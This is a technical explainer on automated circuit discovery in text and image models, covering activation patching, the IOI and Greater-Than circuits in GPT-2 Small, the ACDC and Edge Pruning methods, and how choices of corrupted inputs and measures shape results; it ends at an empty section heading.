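# Automated circuit discovery in text and image models: methods, human work and formal guarantees

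## What a circuit is and how people first found them

A circuit is a small part of a trained neural network that accounts for one thing the network does, such as completing a sentence with the right name or recognising a car. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's parts to work out the algorithms it has learned. They found the first circuits by hand, and the programs that now do some of the searching copy their methods.

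GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually continues the sentence "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number greater than 17. Completing sentences like this is called the Greater-Than task. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) looked for the parts of the model responsible for this behavior. They generated 10,000 sentences with the same pattern, using 120 different nouns in place of "war". For each sentence, they added up the probabilities the model gave to valid end years and subtracted those it gave to invalid ones. This score can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 Small averaged 0.817.

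They treated the model as a computation graph, which represents the network as nodes and edges. The nodes were the model's 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and its 12 multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs (one per layer). An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, while an MLP transforms the information at a single position. An edge joins two nodes when the second takes the output of the first as input. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network in which a great many pairs of nodes are joined this way, because every layer adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that sum. A head in layer 2 therefore has a direct connection to the MLP in layer 11, and the input to any node is the sum of the outputs of the nodes before it.

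The basic experiment on such a graph is activation patching. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first is on a clean input, which triggers the behaviour. The second is on a corrupted input, a matched text without the information that triggers it. In the third run the experimenter swaps one part's value for its value from the other run, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how far the output moves. For Greater-Than the corrupted sentence is the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. A component that normally favours years above 17 will then favour years above 01, and the score falls. (Choosing a good corrupted input is a problem in its own right, which the next section takes up.)

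Hanna and colleagues used a finer version, path patching, which confines the swap to a chosen route. For example, they could corrupt what MLP 10 contributes directly to the output without changing what it passes to layer 11. They patched the direct contribution of each of the 156 components in turn and found that the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. An MLP has no access to earlier positions, so something else had to supply the start year. They repeated the patching one step further back and found a handful of heads, in layers 5 to 9, that attend to the start year and copy it to the position where the MLPs use it.

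They then tested the whole circuit by feeding the 01 sentences to the entire model except along the circuit's paths, which received the normal sentences. The score was 0.727, about 89% of the full model's score. When they swapped the inputs, so that only the circuit received 01 sentences, the score dropped to −0.366, which means that the model now gave wrong years more total probability than right ones.

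### The definition

The first of those two results measures faithfulness: how closely the circuit alone, with everything outside it patched, reproduces the behaviour of the full model. It is this property that separates a circuit from any other piece of the graph. Formally, if the network is a directed graph G = (V, E), a circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C) whose nodes and edges all come from G; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in their survey *Unboxing the Black Box*, put it this way. So far that would admit any subgraph at all. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, supply the missing condition by spelling out what it means to run a circuit on its own. Let i_e be 1 if edge e is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Each node v then receives

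input to v = Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z′_u ], summed over all edges e from a node u to v.

Here z′_u is the output of node u on the corrupted input, and z_u is its output in the present run. z_u can differ from the node's output on a clean run because u may have received some corrupted inputs from upstream. The formula is equivalent to running the ordinary model on the clean input if every edge is in the circuit, and on the corrupted input if none is.

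Those two extremes also define a scale for faithfulness. If b is the full model's score on clean inputs, b′ is its score on corrupted inputs and m is the circuit's score, faithfulness is (m − b′) / (b − b′). A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model on corrupted inputs. Values can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out parts of the model that work against the right answer. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, uses the same ratio but replaces b′ with the score of an empty circuit. The 89% for Greater-Than is the circuit's score divided by the model's, with nothing subtracted, so it is not directly comparable with a normalised score.

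Some researchers patch in a node's average value instead of its value on a corrupted input, and others patch in zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues call their own definition of a circuit operational because what counts as the circuit depends on how one draws the graph, selects edges and measures faithfulness. That seems right, so a claim to have found "the" circuit for a task is always shorthand for a longer claim that includes those choices.

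### A car detector, read from the weights

The idea of a circuit is older than this definition and comes from image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined a circuit as a set of features joined by weights, with edges only between adjacent layers. A feature here is usually what a single neuron responds to. The paper's main subject was InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into categories. In such a network, each neuron passes a small window over the layer beneath it, so the connection between two neurons is a grid of numbers, one for each place in the window. A positive number means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that place, and a negative number means that it inhibits it.

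One of their examples is a car detector in a middle-to-late layer named mixed4c. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes how they found it. They used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until a given neuron fires strongly, and came upon a neuron that responds to cars. They then looked at the three neurons in the layer below with the largest weights into it, and found that these responded to wheels, windows and car bodies. The grids of weights also showed where each part had to be, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so a reader can see the rule for detecting a car directly in the weights.

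This evidence is attractive because the weights are exact and anyone can inspect them. But a large weight shows only that one neuron could strongly affect another. Whether it does depends on how strongly the earlier neuron fires on real pictures and on the combined effect of the many smaller weights. Rajaram and colleagues later tested this on a version of InceptionV1 that they had retrained on composite images. Cutting neurons chosen by the size of their weights hardly changed classification, much like cutting neurons at random. This is evidence against treating weight size as a good general guide to causal importance. Their work still gives the car circuit itself fairly good support, since their own automatic method recovered all four of its neurons.

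Olah and colleagues noticed a second difficulty themselves. In the layer after the car detector, the network has no neuron dedicated to cars. It spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, which they called superposition. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, so an observer can learn very little from it. They were still confident that most neurons are understandable, and they said this confidence came from thousands of hours of studying neurons one at a time.

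### Twenty-six heads for one name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used patching to find the best-known circuit in a language model. They studied which name GPT-2 Small supplies after an opening like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. They measured success by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. GPT-2 Small averages 3.56 and ranks the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

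The researchers worked backward from the output. For every attention head, they replaced its direct contribution with the one it makes on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how the logit difference changed. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused a large drop. These heads attend mainly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to, so the researchers named them name movers. They then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from "John". One step further back, they found heads that respond to the repetition of "John". Together, these heads carry out a procedure that a person could follow: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains.

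The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which surprised Wang and colleagues. Heads in one class make the right answer less likely. The researchers found the other class when they disabled all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not ordinarily carry the right name to the output began to do so. They called these heads backup name movers. Such heads make it harder to find circuits by patching, since a part can look unimportant merely because another part compensates for its loss.

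With everything else in the attention layers set to average values, the 26 heads alone reproduce 87% of the full model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. To test whether the circuit was complete, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the effects. The two stayed close when the heads were chosen at random or class by class. But a search designed to find bad cases found sets for which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect, so the circuit must lack something that the model uses. Even this careful study of one narrow behaviour in a small model left other gaps. Its main experiments made no interventions on MLPs, although the model cannot do the task with all the MLPs after the first layer disabled, and the researchers skipped some checks on individual heads for lack of time.

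### Three steps, one of them automated

By 2023 several such studies existed, and Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that they all went about things in much the same way. They described the common procedure as three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that brings it out, and a measure of how well the model performs it.
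2. Choose the graph, that is, decide whether the nodes will be whole layers, attention heads, single neurons or something else, and whether each position in the text gets nodes of its own.
3. Patch repeatedly, starting at the output and moving back, and remove every node and edge that turns out not to matter.

In practice researchers repeat these steps several times, changing the inputs or the level of detail, until the result satisfies them. In the IOI study, the first step was to choose the logit difference and the sentences about Mary and John, the second was to settle on attention heads at particular positions, and the third was the long series of path patching experiments.

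Conmy and colleagues then wrote a program, ACDC, to automate the third step. In Atkinson and Prakash's course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2024), Atkinson gives a personal view that the program mattered less than the ideas that the search can be automated and that a search program can be graded against circuits already found by hand. This grading is imperfect because, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, the people who found those circuits probably included some edges that do not belong and missed others that do.

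"Automated circuit discovery" thus refers only to the third step. A person still supplies the behaviour, the inputs, the measure and the graph, and usually has to work out afterwards what the parts the program keeps do.

### Counting the edges

The main reason to automate that step is the size of the graph. In the usual count for GPT-2 Small, each attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. The query and key together determine which earlier positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. An earlier node can affect any of the three inputs, so it has three edges to each later head. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, break down the total number of edges as follows.

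| Edges in GPT-2 Small | Number |
|---|---|
| From one attention head to another | 28,512 |
| Between a head and an MLP or the model's input | 3,744 |
| Among the MLPs and the input | 78 |
| From any node to the output | 157 |
| **Total** | **32,491** |

The first row is easy to verify. Twelve layers make 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each pair of layers contains 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, and each pair of heads has three edges, which gives 66 × 144 × 3 = 28,512 edges.

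Researchers working by hand do not test all 32,491 edges. In the Greater-Than and IOI studies, they followed only the strongest leads back from the output, an approach that can miss parts of a circuit. A computer can test every edge once, using one run of the model for each. It cannot test every combination, because there are 2 to the power 32,491 possible subgraphs, a number with 9,781 digits. Combinations matter, as the backup heads showed. Most edges are irrelevant to any given task, but researchers do not know in advance which ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) extracted 330 circuits from GPT-2 Small under varying settings, and only 464 edges appeared in even one of them. By Conmy and colleagues' count, the hand-found IOI circuit contains 1,041 edges.

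GPT-2 Small is also tiny by present standards. *Query Circuits* (2025) gives 2,235,025 edges for GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family, and 1,592,881 for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Llama has the smaller graph despite having over five times as many parameters, because the number of edges depends on the number of layers and heads, not their size. The level of detail can affect the graph's size more than the choice of model does. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that if every position in the text has its own nodes, as in Wang and colleagues' study, the graph for an IOI sentence grows to roughly 590,000 edges in GPT-2 Small and over 25 million in Llama-3-8B.

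## Choosing the behaviour, the corrupted input and the measure

Before a program can search a graph of this size, someone has to choose the behaviour it will look for. The model must be able to do the task. When Mueller and colleagues checked this for the models in their benchmark, GPT-2 Small gave the right name in 92% of IOI sentences, but it answered only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and no addition problems correctly. There is therefore little point in looking for its addition circuit. Conmy and colleagues note that researchers usually pick a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one tends to involve a mixture of circuits, which is harder to interpret.

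Naming the behaviour does not fully specify the task. Mueller and colleagues argue that the corrupted input and the measure largely define it. If the corrupted IOI sentence replaces one of the original names with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from producing the right name.

### What to put in place of a removed part

To remove an edge, a researcher has to replace the value it carries to the receiving node. Zero is the simplest replacement and needs no second input. But a node's normal output may be far from zero, and later nodes may depend on the part of it that never changes. Using the node's average output over a dataset keeps that constant part and erases only what varies between inputs.

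Conmy and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier work that replacing a node's value with zero or an average can push the model into states that no real input produces. The output may then change because the state is unusual, and not because the model has lost information it needed. Using a value from a corrupted input reduces this problem, since the node does take that value on some input, but does not remove it, since a partly patched model still combines values from two different inputs.

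Another option, common in 2023, is to add noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with word swaps on models of up to six billion parameters. They either added strong random noise to the model's representation of the key words or replaced those words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They then restored clean values to see which parts of the model repaired the answer. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16 that barely showed up with swaps.

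Their IOI experiments suggest why. On clean sentences, the name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap, they showed the same pattern with the two names reversed, but after noise they divided their attention almost evenly between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered all of the logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda called this evidence tentative and recommended swaps wherever possible.

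The case for corrupted inputs would look settled if it were not for two toy models. Conmy and colleagues used tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that the true circuit is known in advance. One model computes what proportion of the items so far in a list are the letter x, and the other reverses a list. The table gives ACDC's score for recovering the known edges of these circuits, and of three that people had found by hand. The score is the area under a curve that plots the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included, and 1 is perfect. (In the Docstring task, a four-layer model fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code.)

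| Task | Values from corrupted inputs | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Proportion (tracr) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Reverse (tracr) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The tracr result deserves more weight than results from two toy models usually would, because these are the only models here whose correct circuits are known for certain. Researchers found the reference circuits for the other three tasks by patching with corrupted inputs or averages, which may favour the first column.

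A likely explanation is that a corrupted input can expose an edge only if the edge carries different values on the two inputs. Conmy and colleagues made their corrupted lists by shuffling the examples, and two short lists often have the same item in some positions. They also failed to detect parts of the circuit that depend only on an item's position until they randomised the position information too. Setting edges to zero changes every edge that carries a nonzero value. In a compiled model this probably does little harm elsewhere, because the unused parts contribute nothing, but that is rarely true of a trained model.

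Mueller and colleagues found a milder version of the same pattern. They ran one search method with different replacement values and measured how far faithfulness lay from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes. For IOI in GPT-2 Small the distance was 0.03 with corrupted inputs, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with constants that they had trained to do as little harm as possible. They expected this, because they also tested the circuits with corrupted inputs. On a model that they had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, averages did slightly better at recovering the true edges (0.78 against 0.73). Corrupted inputs are still a sensible default for trained models, but a circuit that appears with only one kind of replacement value needs a second look. (Some proofs, covered later, hold for a whole range of values at once.)

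### Corrupted sentences

In text, researchers usually change a name or a number and keep the rest of the sentence the same, as in the Greater-Than and IOI studies. To study how GPT-2 Small chooses "he" after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", researchers replaced the name with "That person". The replacement should have the same number of tokens (the units in which the model reads text) as the original. Otherwise, the later tokens shift position and the two runs no longer line up. Mueller and colleagues used only names that are a single token in every model they tested.

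The circuit will mostly exclude parts of the model that respond to what the two sentences share. Both IOI sentences describe someone giving something to someone, so the parts that respond to this have similar activations in both, and patching them changes little. Researchers generally want to exclude these parts because doing so separates the choice of name from general grammar.

The choice of which word to change determines which parts of the model patching finds. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the three name movers. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. They suggest that different corruptions trace different information through the model, and advise trying several.

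### Corrupted photographs

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. A zebra covers many patches, and different ones in every photograph, so there is no single token to swap. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) handles this with Vi-CD, which applies ACDC's edge removal to vision transformers. Vi-CD corrupts a photograph by cutting out the zebra and filling the hole with an inpainting model, a network that generates plausible pixels for a missing region. If the hole were left blank, the vision transformer might react to the hole itself, which is the same objection as to setting activations to zero inside the network.

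The images come from ForAug, which Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, built for another purpose: training classifiers on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. They started from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each photograph they gave a segmentation model, which outlines objects, the class name along with a broader category, for example a sorrel as a type of horse. They repeated this with still broader categories to get up to three candidate outlines. For each one they cut out the object, filled the hole, and scored the resulting pair of images with six trained classifiers:

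score = log(F) + log(1 − B) + 2 · log(1 − |s − 0.1|)

F is the average probability that the classifiers assign to the correct class when given only the object on a grey background. B is the same average for the filled background, and s is the object's size divided by the background's. The first term rewards an outline that captures the object, the second penalises a background from which the classifiers can still identify the class, and the third discourages very large cut-outs. Nauen and colleagues kept the best-scoring outline for each photograph, then discarded backgrounds that were at least 80% inpainted, about a tenth of the total.

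They checked the outlines against boxes that people had drawn around the objects, and found that 91.0% of the outlined area fell inside the boxes. From this and related tests they conclude that the method fully neutralises the backgrounds. That seems too strong, because an outline can lie entirely inside the box and still miss a leg, and the score is only used to pick the best of three candidates, all of which may leave some trace of the object. Someone who swaps a name in a sentence knows exactly what has changed, but with photographs that depends on how well several other neural networks worked.

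The method also tends to leave the background out of the circuit, even when the classifier uses it. Suppose a model recognises boats partly by the water around them. The water is in both images, so the edges that carry information about it have nearly the same values in both runs, and the search will tend to remove them. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it steers the circuit towards the object and away from accidental associations. This helps in finding out how the model recognises a boat's shape, but classifiers also rely on backgrounds. Nauen and colleagues measured this reliance by the accuracy that models lose when an object appears on an unrelated background.

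A circuit found this way can therefore leave out part of what the model does. It may also look more self-sufficient than it is, because when researchers run the circuit alone, all the edges outside it carry values from the corrupted image, which still contains the water. To study the role of the background, researchers could instead keep the object and change the scene, which is easy with ForAug's separate cut-outs and backgrounds.

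The "clean" input can be the altered one. Żukowska and colleagues also looked for the circuit through which words written on a picture mislead a model. They used the picture with the writing on it as the clean input, because the writing triggers the behaviour.

### The measure

A search also needs a number for how much each patch changes the output. The logit difference, used in the IOI study, compares the scores of two answers. KL divergence compares the full probability distributions. If P(y) is the full model's probability for answer y and Q(y) is the patched model's, it is

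KL = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all possible answers.

Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence for language models because it doesn't require choosing a wrong answer and it counts any departure from the full model as damage. The logit difference can give a circuit a better score for exceeding the full model. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.6 for the full model. ACDC's recovery score fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than when task-specific measures replaced KL divergence.

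Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for patching one part at a time. A head that raises the score of every name equally does not change the logit difference, which is appropriate because that head does not help to choose between names. They advise against using the probability of the right answer because, unlike the logit difference, it cannot fall below zero. Their corruption had already reduced this probability to 0.03 on average, which left little room for a head that works against the right answer to lower it further, and they missed one such head as a result.

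ACDC nevertheless failed to find these harmful heads at any threshold when it used the logit difference. This is compatible with Zhang and Nanda's result because they looked for large effects in either direction, whereas a program designed to keep the logit difference high will discard a head whose removal raises it. With KL divergence, ACDC found the harmful heads, but only at a very low threshold that also included many heads absent from the hand-found circuit.

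KL divergence has a drawback for fast methods that estimate a patch's effect from gradients, that is, from how quickly the measure changes as a value is varied slightly. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the two distributions are identical before any patching, so KL divergence is zero. It cannot be negative, so zero is its minimum, where every gradient is also zero. A gradient method would then give every edge a score of zero, however important the edge is. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures instead. ACDC avoids the problem because it makes each patch and measures the result.

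For image classifiers, Żukowska and colleagues chose the target logit difference, a single number based on the score of the class under study. They argue that it bears directly on the classifier's decision, and that comparing whole distributions makes less sense for models without a fixed vocabulary. The second argument fits OpenCLIP, which matches images to whatever labels the user writes, but is weaker for their other model, an ImageNet classifier with a fixed list of classes. They judge the finished circuit by classification accuracy instead, which helps guard against accepting a circuit that does well only on the measure used to find it.

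### The level of detail

Finer graphs can separate jobs that coarser ones merge. In the Docstring model, one head does different things at two positions in the text. Conmy and colleagues could not see this in ACDC's output because they had not given each position its own nodes, which would have slowed the search considerably. In the pronoun task they did split the graph by position, and found that the MLP in layer 7 is important at the word "is", right after the name. Splitting by position works when all the sentences follow one template. It is less natural for photographs, because the same patch may show a zebra's head in one picture and grass in the next.

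Nodes can also be as small as single neurons. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC at this level on the tracr proportion model and recovered a graph with no unnecessary nodes. They note that the model is small enough for a person to inspect every part anyway.

The choice between nodes and edges affects how small a circuit can look. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a node's neurons as the same fraction of those edges. By this count, with comparable gradient methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.38 for node circuits and 0.03 for edge circuits. Part of that gap follows from the counting rule, since keeping a node means counting edges that the task may not need.

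Faithfulness scores also depend on the patching method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the hand-found IOI circuit, whose published score of 87% came from patching nodes at particular positions with averages. Patching edges at those positions instead, which matches the original hypothesis more closely, raised the median score well above 100%.

Żukowska and colleagues made their graph coarser so that the search would take less compute. All the attention heads in a layer share one input node but keep separate outputs, which divides the number of candidate edges by roughly the number of heads per layer. The resulting circuit can show which head sent a signal, but not which head in a later layer used it.

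### Two tasks in full

The table describes one ACDC run from Conmy and colleagues and one Vi-CD task from Żukowska and colleagues. The threshold is how much an edge must matter to be kept.

| Choice | Text: indirect object | Image: zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 Small | ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet |
| Behaviour | Completing the sentence with the name of the person who receives the milk | Classifying the picture as a zebra |
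| Clean inputs | 50 sentences from one template, in which one of two people gives the other a bottle of milk | 128 ImageNet photographs of zebras, all of which the model classifies correctly |
| Corrupted inputs | The same template with three unrelated names | The same photographs with the zebra cut out and the hole inpainted |
| Replacement values | From the corrupted sentence | From the corrupted photograph |
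| Measure during the search | KL divergence from the full model | Target logit difference |
| Nodes | Attention heads and MLPs, not split by position or into query, key and value | Attention heads and MLPs, with one shared input node for the heads in each layer |
| Threshold | 0.0575 | 0.0551, set separately for each class with the aim of keeping over 80% of performance |

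## Removing connections one at a time or with a learned mask

Once someone has made the choices in that table, ACDC can run the search automatically. Conmy and colleagues present it as a short algorithm, in which G is the full graph and H is a copy from which the algorithm removes connections.

1. Start with H equal to G. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed it.
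2. Take the next node, v, and go through the nodes that feed it.
3. For each such node w, remove the edge from w to v provisionally, by giving v the value that w has on the corrupted input.
4. Run the model in this state and compute the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's, averaged over the examples.
5. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
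6. When no nodes remain, return H.

In symbols, an edge goes if KL(G ‖ H without the edge) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ.

Because of the second term, ACDC compares each removal with the current H, which already lacks every edge deleted so far. τ therefore limits the harm of a single removal but not the total. In the IOI run described above, τ was 0.0575. Twelve removals that each raised the divergence by nearly that much would bring it to about 0.69, which is roughly what one gets by choosing between the two names at random.

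The search is faster when the circuit is small, because it can skip the edges that feed a node once that node has lost all its outgoing edges and can no longer affect the output. The IOI run took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, but some runs on a finer graph that kept more than a tenth of the edges took several hours.

### When either of two signals would do

ACDC is a greedy search that never reconsiders an edge once it has deleted it. This can mislead, because the edges it keeps can depend on the order in which it tests them. Suppose a node outputs the larger of two signals, a and b, which are both 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. If ACDC first replaces a with its corrupted value, the output stays at 1, so it deletes a's edge. Replacing b as well lowers the output to 0, so it keeps b's edge. If it had started with b, it would have kept a's edge instead.

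Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but each misrepresents the network. Someone who saw only b in the circuit would expect the behaviour to disappear if b were removed from the full model, but it would persist because a would still be there.

Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer whose MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When x and y are each 0 or 1, this equals the larger of the two. ACDC found only one of the two inputs, as expected. The search order also mattered in a less artificial case, a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"). ACDC normally goes through a layer's heads from the highest number to the lowest, but here the opposite order gave better results. The numbering of heads is arbitrary, so ideally it would not affect the results.

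The backup name movers in GPT-2 Small suggest that real models contain such arrangements too. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls them OR gates and proposes a second search in the opposite direction, starting from the corrupted run and restoring clean values. In the example, restoring either a or b raises the output from 0 to 1, so this search finds both. If the output needs both signals, however, restoring one alone does nothing, and the second search misses them. The ordinary search finds both in that case, so the paper combines the two searches.

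On GPT-2 Small, the combined circuits varied less between random seeds than circuits from the ordinary search, and removing them hurt the model's performance on the task more. Both kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so measuring only faithfulness would not reveal that the ordinary search had left something out.

### What ACDC recovers

The best-known result for ACDC comes from the Greater-Than task, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. However, ACDC found only about a quarter of the hand-found circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version.

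It was also a favourable run. It used the task's own score, with τ at 0.01585. Over the whole range of thresholds, that score gives ACDC the recovery figure of 0.461 mentioned earlier, which is below the 0.5 of random guessing. (Conmy and colleagues join the points of each curve in the least favourable way, which lowers all such figures somewhat.)

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods for shrinking or probing networks, which they adapted for circuit discovery. Subnetwork probing gives every component a number between 0 and 1, trains these numbers so that the network stays accurate with few components, and rounds them at the end. It originally used an extra classifier, called a probe, to find where a model stores linguistic information. They dropped the probe and trained the numbers on KL divergence instead.

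The head importance score needs no training. For a component with output C(x) on the clean input and C(x′) on the corrupted one, it is

importance = average over the examples of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C |,

where F is the measure of performance and ∂F/∂C is its gradient with respect to the component's output. The score is high if the output changes a lot between the two inputs in a direction that matters. One then keeps the highest-scoring components.

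The table gives the area under the curve for recovering the edges of five known circuits, with values from corrupted inputs throughout.

| Task | Measure | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Greater-Than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-Than | Probability difference | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
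| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring | Logit difference | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Proportion (tracr) | Distance from right output | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| Reverse (tracr) | Distance from right output | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

With KL divergence, ACDC leads on all three language tasks. It also leads when the comparison counts nodes instead of edges, which is fairer to the other two methods because they select nodes. With the task's own measure, however, it comes last on IOI and Greater-Than. These results support Conmy and colleagues' conclusion that ACDC is competitive but not robust.

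They also tried the methods on a network whose weights they had shuffled so that it could no longer do the task. A good method should fail to find a circuit there. When subnetwork probing and head importance replaced values with zeros, they still found subgraphs that partly imitated the original model. ACDC seems less prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

ACDC found the harmful heads in the IOI circuit only when τ was lowered to 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the value above. At that setting it kept 443 edges, some of them between heads outside the hand-made circuit.

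Those extra heads may be errors, or they may be parts that people overlooked. Scores are reported to three decimals, but the reference circuits are less precise than that. Wang and colleagues described groups of heads, not individual edges, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the groups it feeds. This gave the IOI circuit 1,041 edges. In the original account of Greater-Than, all earlier layers can influence where certain heads attend. These connections would have made up more than half of the circuit, so Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from early MLPs, which they call a compromise.

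In the Docstring task, ACDC may have done better than the researchers who built the circuit by hand. Two of the eight heads in their circuit were irrelevant on the inputs used, and ACDC found another head that the researchers later added themselves. The eight heads with all their connections have 464 edges and a KL divergence of 0.83 from the full model. At a low threshold, ACDC found a circuit with 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33. Comparing circuits by size and faithfulness doesn't require an earlier circuit as a reference, and later work has relied more on this kind of comparison.

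### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, adjust all the edges at once instead of testing them one at a time. They use the formula from the first section, in which each edge passes on either its present value or its corrupted one, but they let the mask take any value from 0 to 1. An edge with a mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the present value plus 30% of the corrupted one. Because the output changes smoothly with the masks, gradient descent can train them while the model's weights stay fixed.

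Training minimises

loss = KL divergence from the full model + λ₁ (t − s) + λ₂ (t − s)².

Here s is the share of edges removed so far, and t is a target that rises steadily from 0 over most of training. The masks are trained to lower the loss, while λ₁ and λ₂ are trained to raise it, so the penalty keeps growing as long as s is below t.

At the end, every mask must be rounded to 0 or 1, which could damage the circuit if many masks had settled near 0.5. To avoid this, Bhaskar and colleagues draw each mask from a random distribution that extends slightly below 0 and above 1, then clip the draws to between 0 and 1. Many draws therefore equal exactly 0 or 1, and training adjusts how likely each is. The method also gives every node a mask, which multiplies the masks of its outgoing edges. This helps because very small circuits were hard to reach with edge masks alone, and a node mask can remove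 many edges at once.

The method, Edge Pruning, gained most on the harder tasks. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, it found a circuit as faithful as an ACDC circuit that had 2.65 times as many edges. On IOI with one template, and on the choice between "he" and "she", it did only slightly better than ACDC, and only for small circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that testing edges one by one is good enough for such simple tasks. Like ACDC, Edge Pruning recovered both tracr circuits perfectly with zeros as replacement values. Unlike earlier researchers, Bhaskar and colleagues tested the circuits on examples not used in the search.

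They timed the methods on the larger IOI dataset, using one H100 GPU and keeping about 3.4% of the edges. EAP, covered in the next section, estimates the importance of all edges from gradients. Each entry gives the KL divergence from the full model (lower is better) and the time taken.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | Not run |
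| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

At this size, ACDC's circuits do worse than a coin toss. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of examples, so 100,000 examples would take nearly four months. Edge Pruning's running time barely changes, but only because it trains for a fixed 3,000 steps with 32 examples each. It uses each example about 480 times when there are 200, and most of them once when there are 100,000.

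Learned masks do not solve the problem of the two signals. If the masks on a and b are both 1, training can lower either one to 0 without changing the output, and the penalty on size favors doing so. The starting values and random draws determine which signal remains. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 random seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but two of them typically shared only 50% to 70% of the edges found in either.

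### A model with 3.9 million edges

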